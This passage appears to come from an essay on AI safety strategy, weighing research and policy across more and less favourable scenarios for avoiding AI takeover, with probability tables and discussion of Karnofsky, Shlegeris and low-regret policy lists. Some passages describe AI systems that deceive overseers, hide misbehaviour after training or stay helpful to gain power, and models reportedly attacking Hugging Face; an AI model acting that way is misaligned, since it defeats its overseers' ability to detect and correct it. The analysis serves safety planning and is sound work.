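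People who make one such assumption tend to make another when they meet the next problem. A commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying "you get to do this approximately once without it being a bad idea".

For example, a researcher might assume that alignment is fairly easy (50% likely), that the leading company is careful (40%), that it has a four-month lead (20%), and that the government won't interfere (70%). None of these assumptions is absurd, but if they are independent, all four hold in only 2.8% of worlds. A project that does 3 units of good in those worlds has a value of 0.08, less than a tenth of Z's.

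Ladish agrees that people shouldn't bet on "comfortable improbabilities", but he makes an exception for things that have to work if humanity is to survive. He thinks it is legitimate to work on one of these even if the others will probably fail. That seems right, but it is easy to overestimate what the work achieves. If survival requires three independent things that are each 30% likely, the chance of survival is 2.7%. Raising one of them to 50% makes it 4.5%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. A researcher who assumes the other two will succeed will think the gain is 20 points, about 11 times the actual figure.

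### How bad the unfavourable worlds are

Playing to outs makes sense only if the other worlds can't be saved. Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the log odds of survival, a scale on which every doubling of the odds counts equally. The next table shows how one doubling changes Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover, with a nearly hopeless world added for comparison.

| World | Chance of avoiding takeover | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
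|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 84% | 12 |
| Plan C | 40% | 57% | 17 |
| Plan D | 25% | 40% | 15 |
| Nearly hopeless | 1% | 2% | 1 |

If Lifland is roughly right, Plan D still has a substantial chance of avoiding takeover and is much more likely to occur than Plan A. Suppose D has a 35% chance of occurring and A has a 10% chance. Doubling the odds of avoiding takeover in D would then add about 5 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding it, while doubling them in A would add about 1. Even removing all the remaining risk from Plan A would add only 2.8 points.

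The comparison is too favourable to Plan D, because ten employees with little computing power will find it much harder to double the odds than a whole industry with ten years. The comparison also depends on how hard alignment is. Someone as pessimistic as Soares would put Plan D near the bottom row and so have good reason to concentrate on worlds where governments step in.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris bases his case for more work on pessimistic scenarios on both terms in the formula. He thinks it pretty likely that at least some competitive AI companies will have no more political will than this scenario assumes if powerful AI arrives soon, and he thinks people could substantially improve the situation. One commenter added that these scenarios are neglected. The commenter had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, while others planned for the 2030s or later,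 and thought people avoided the nearer dates partly because it is hard to plan for them. If these scenarios are neglected, an additional researcher can probably do more by working on the case of a rushed developer than on that of a careful one.

Another commenter replied that alignment plans differ hugely in how useful they could be, so the best choice may be a plan that works only in a minority of futures. Project X is in this position when more than 30% of worlds are favourable.

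Another argument for research aimed at unfavourable worlds is that it often works in favourable ones too, while the reverse is less common. A careful company can use a cheap probe designed for a careless one, but a careless company has no use for a detailed plan for a six-month pause. If Project Y also did 0.6 units of good in favourable worlds, its value at 20% would be 0.92, just above Z's.

The card game analogy also leaves out work that is useful even in worlds where a good outcome is out of reach. Losing narrowly at Magic is no better than losing badly, but some AI disasters would be worse than others. One commenter suggested that people who can't make things go well could still try to prevent the failures that seem exceptionally bad.

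### Changing which world we are in

So far this section has treated the probabilities of favourable and unfavourable worlds as fixed. Another view is that technical work helps too little in an unfavourable world, so people should try to make a favourable one more likely. MIRI moved in this direction in 2024, shifting from technical research towards policy and communication. A reader who welcomed the change argued in a comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down capabilities work.

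Moving the world up a tier increases the chance of avoiding takeover by the probability shifted times the difference in that chance between the two tiers. By Lifland's estimates, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.47 points, and shifting it from D to C adds 0.15. If Plan D is 35% likely, a technical project that raises the chance of avoiding takeover under D from 25% to 26% adds 0.35 points overall. To match that project, a campaign would have to shift about 0.75 points of probability from D to A, or about 2.3 points from D to C.

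Nobody has good figures for how easy either task is. Even a gain of 0.75 points would take a large effort, because it requires shifting the policy of two governments. The work also requires different people. The same reader thought MIRI's main difficulty would be whether staff hired for technical skill could do policy and outreach.

#### Evidence of risk

Technical researchers can also move the world up a tier by producing evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, suggests in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) that a single really convincing demonstration could greatly strengthen the case for safety standards. He imagines a system that misbehaves at first but appears to behave extremely well after its developers train it not to misbehave. Researchers then look inside it and find that it is checking every situation for a chance to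 misbehave secretly.

Events in 2026 support the idea that evidence can change what people do. OpenAI paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, and the US government restricted an Anthropic model over its cyber capabilities. thezvi also points to the 2020 pandemic, when governments ordered lockdowns and handed out trillions in cash, which hardly anyone had thought possible that January. But these were all responses to real events or capabilities, which are harder to dismiss than a laboratory demonstration.

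Researchers may also have no bad behaviour to demonstrate. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky said that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. He thought researchers might find some signs of deception in its internal activity, but were unlikely to have anything really convincing if it never behaved badly. Research on evidence of risk is therefore most useful if AI systems start to misbehave before they are good at hiding it.

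A commenter under Shlegeris's post suggested another way to reach a more favourable world. AI companies could develop a method of proving how far ahead they are without revealing anything that would help rivals catch up, and make enforceable promises to give way if a rival proves a large enough lead. A company that is far behind may keep racing because it doesn't know it has lost. If it gave way, the leader would have less reason to hurry.

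### Karnofsky on success with little further effort

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky argues there is at least a 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He describes how takeover could be avoided in two stages.

In the first stage, developers find it fairly easy to align AI of roughly human ability. Training on human writing gives a system human concepts, such as doing what a supervisor intends. A little reinforcement learning may then be enough to make the system act on that concept. Simple measures help, such as training "watchdog" AIs to argue that another AI is dangerous.

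In the second stage, aligned AI systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems might find an alignment method that needs few resources and works for much stronger systems, or produce evidence that persuades governments to act. They might also become so good at fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable AI.

Karnofsky lists three common objections:

- AI may quickly become much more powerful than the people supervising it.
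- It may be very hard to build human-level AI that doesn't have ambitious goals of its own.
- Attack may be so much easier than defence that even a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe.

He considers each of these three plausible but less than 50% likely. If each had a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 12.5%. At 40% each, it would be 22%. These figures are consistent with his claim of at least 10%, but also with a very high risk of takeover.

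The first stage also looks less likely than it did in 2023. Karnofsky was encouraged that the best models of the time had received only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, though he guessed this would get worse. By 2026, OpenAI's largest planned run was a reinforcement learning run, and the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. A reader commenting on *Success without dignity* also objected that societies don't seem to be getting better at fixing the problems new technology creates, citing social media and obesity.

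Karnofsky was still hopeful in 2025. He told Wiblin that humanity's handling of AI deserved close to 0 out of 10, but he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remained reckless. He joined Anthropic that year, and his wife is its president, so he has a large financial stake in people believing that companies can build AI and have it go well.

His argument changes which research looks useful. If humanity needs a miracle, little matters except gaining time and finding brilliant people with new ideas. If the chances of success are middling, every bit of progress helps, including dull work on standards and security. He compares a bad response to AI with a bed net full of holes, which still gives some protection against malaria.

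The *Playbook* looks for work where a small success helps a little and a large success helps a lot, even if people badly neglect everything else. It lists alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security, but acknowledges that security mostly fails the second half of the test. Applying the test to more specific projects would favour ones like Z.

It would also favour safety measures cheap enough for companies to adopt without falling behind. Karnofsky takes the campaign for cage-free eggs as his model. Advocates stopped trying to turn people vegan and instead asked companies for pledges. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were bad publicity, and he thinks they have kept perhaps half or more of the pledges.

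### Low-regret policies

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), look for policies that would be worth having whether or not automated AI research turns out to be dangerous. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the costs. They want each policy to meet five criteria:

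- It targets only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely.
- It doesn't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is a judgement.

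| Recommendation | Cost or scale | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Expand CAISI | At least $84 million a year | Any world where the US government takes an interest |
| Build and test ways to verify how others use their chips | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars for one test cluster | Plan A, or a deal between companies |
| Use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software | A three-year national effort | Every world |
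| Watch for new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and clinics | $80 million a year | Every world |
| Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | A US advantage in computing power of well over 100 to 1, up from about 10 to 1 | Plan B |

Six of the 23 recommendations are about verification. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it, so a few more could make a real difference. This helps justify verification work even though Plan A is unlikely.

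The chip controls fit the label less well, because someone who hopes for Plan A could well regret them. Fist and colleagues say that these and other measures could lengthen the US lead over China from about eight months to more than two years, which would give the US more time and a stronger position in negotiations. But a country with a two-year lead may see less reason to negotiate, as in the earlier bargaining example.

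#### Is safe work enough?

Vitalik Buterin, whom thezvi quotes, supports defensive technology for a similar reason. He is unsure about superintelligence, so he favours secure software, pandemic defences and secure food supplies, which he calls "clearly worth doing in both worlds". thezvi agrees that these measures are good but says they won't be enough if superintelligence arrives.

This is a fair objection to Project Z as well. The formula treats every unit of good as equally valuable. Suppose instead that preventing a takeover takes at least 1.5 units, and anything less achieves nothing. Of the three projects, only X can then succeed alone. But if another team is already working on Y, adding Z brings the total in unfavourable worlds to 1.9, which is enough. If the chance of a favourable world is 20%, Y and Z together prevent a takeover in 80% of worlds. Adding X to Y would prevent one in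 only 20%, so it is hard to judge a project without knowing what everyone else is doing.

"Low-regret" can also be misleading. In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice for the actual world. By that measure, Z can be a bad choice, because in a favourable world it does 2.1 units less good than X, while the regret from choosing X is at most 1 unit. Fist and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy that costs little if the danger isn't real. Their list is a sensible place to start because few people should object to it, but a list chosen this way will tend to leave out the expensive measures that would matter most if the danger is real.

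### Could preparing for a rush encourage one?

Some people worry that safeguards for a rushed company will make rushing more acceptable. Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a risk leads people to take more of that risk. An example with invented numbers shows when this effect could outweigh the safeguards' benefit.

Suppose a company is equally likely to rush a model out or to wait. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if it rushes and 10% if it waits, so the overall risk is 25%. A weak safeguard cuts the risk of rushing to 35%, but if it also makes the company more than 60% likely to rush, the overall risk rises above 25%. A strong safeguard that cuts the risk of rushing to 20% would help even if the company became certain to rush.

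Suppose the managers were 90% likely to rush anyway, which makes the overall risk 37%. Even the weak safeguard then helps, because the risk with it can't rise above 35%. Moral hazard is therefore a greater concern under Plan C, where managers might still choose to wait, than under Plan D. Karnofsky makes a related point about careful people who join AI companies. He thinks most of those pushing AI forward don't believe in the risk or don't care about it, so their decisions hardly depend on what careful people do.

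The evidence is limited and mixed. OpenAI ended its September pause once it had new defences, so better safeguards seem to shorten pauses. Shorter pauses are a problem only if the safeguards are worse than managers think, and outside reviewers had found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. But cheap safeguards might also make a company more willing to admit that a model is dangerous, which Anthropic's old policy discouraged.

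Fist and colleagues describe something like moral hazard as a benefit. They think the US government might not have restricted Anthropic's model if the country's software had been more secure, and that a more resilient society could let AI advance further before anyone had to slow it down. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, since secure software makes a capable model less dangerous. But it would be a mistake to relax about AI takeover for the same reason, because securing software removes only some of the ways an AI could gain power.

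People who build safeguards for rushed companies can limit the problem by publishing how often the safeguards fail. A manager who knows that a safeguard only cuts the risk from 40% to 35% has little reason to release a model sooner because of it.
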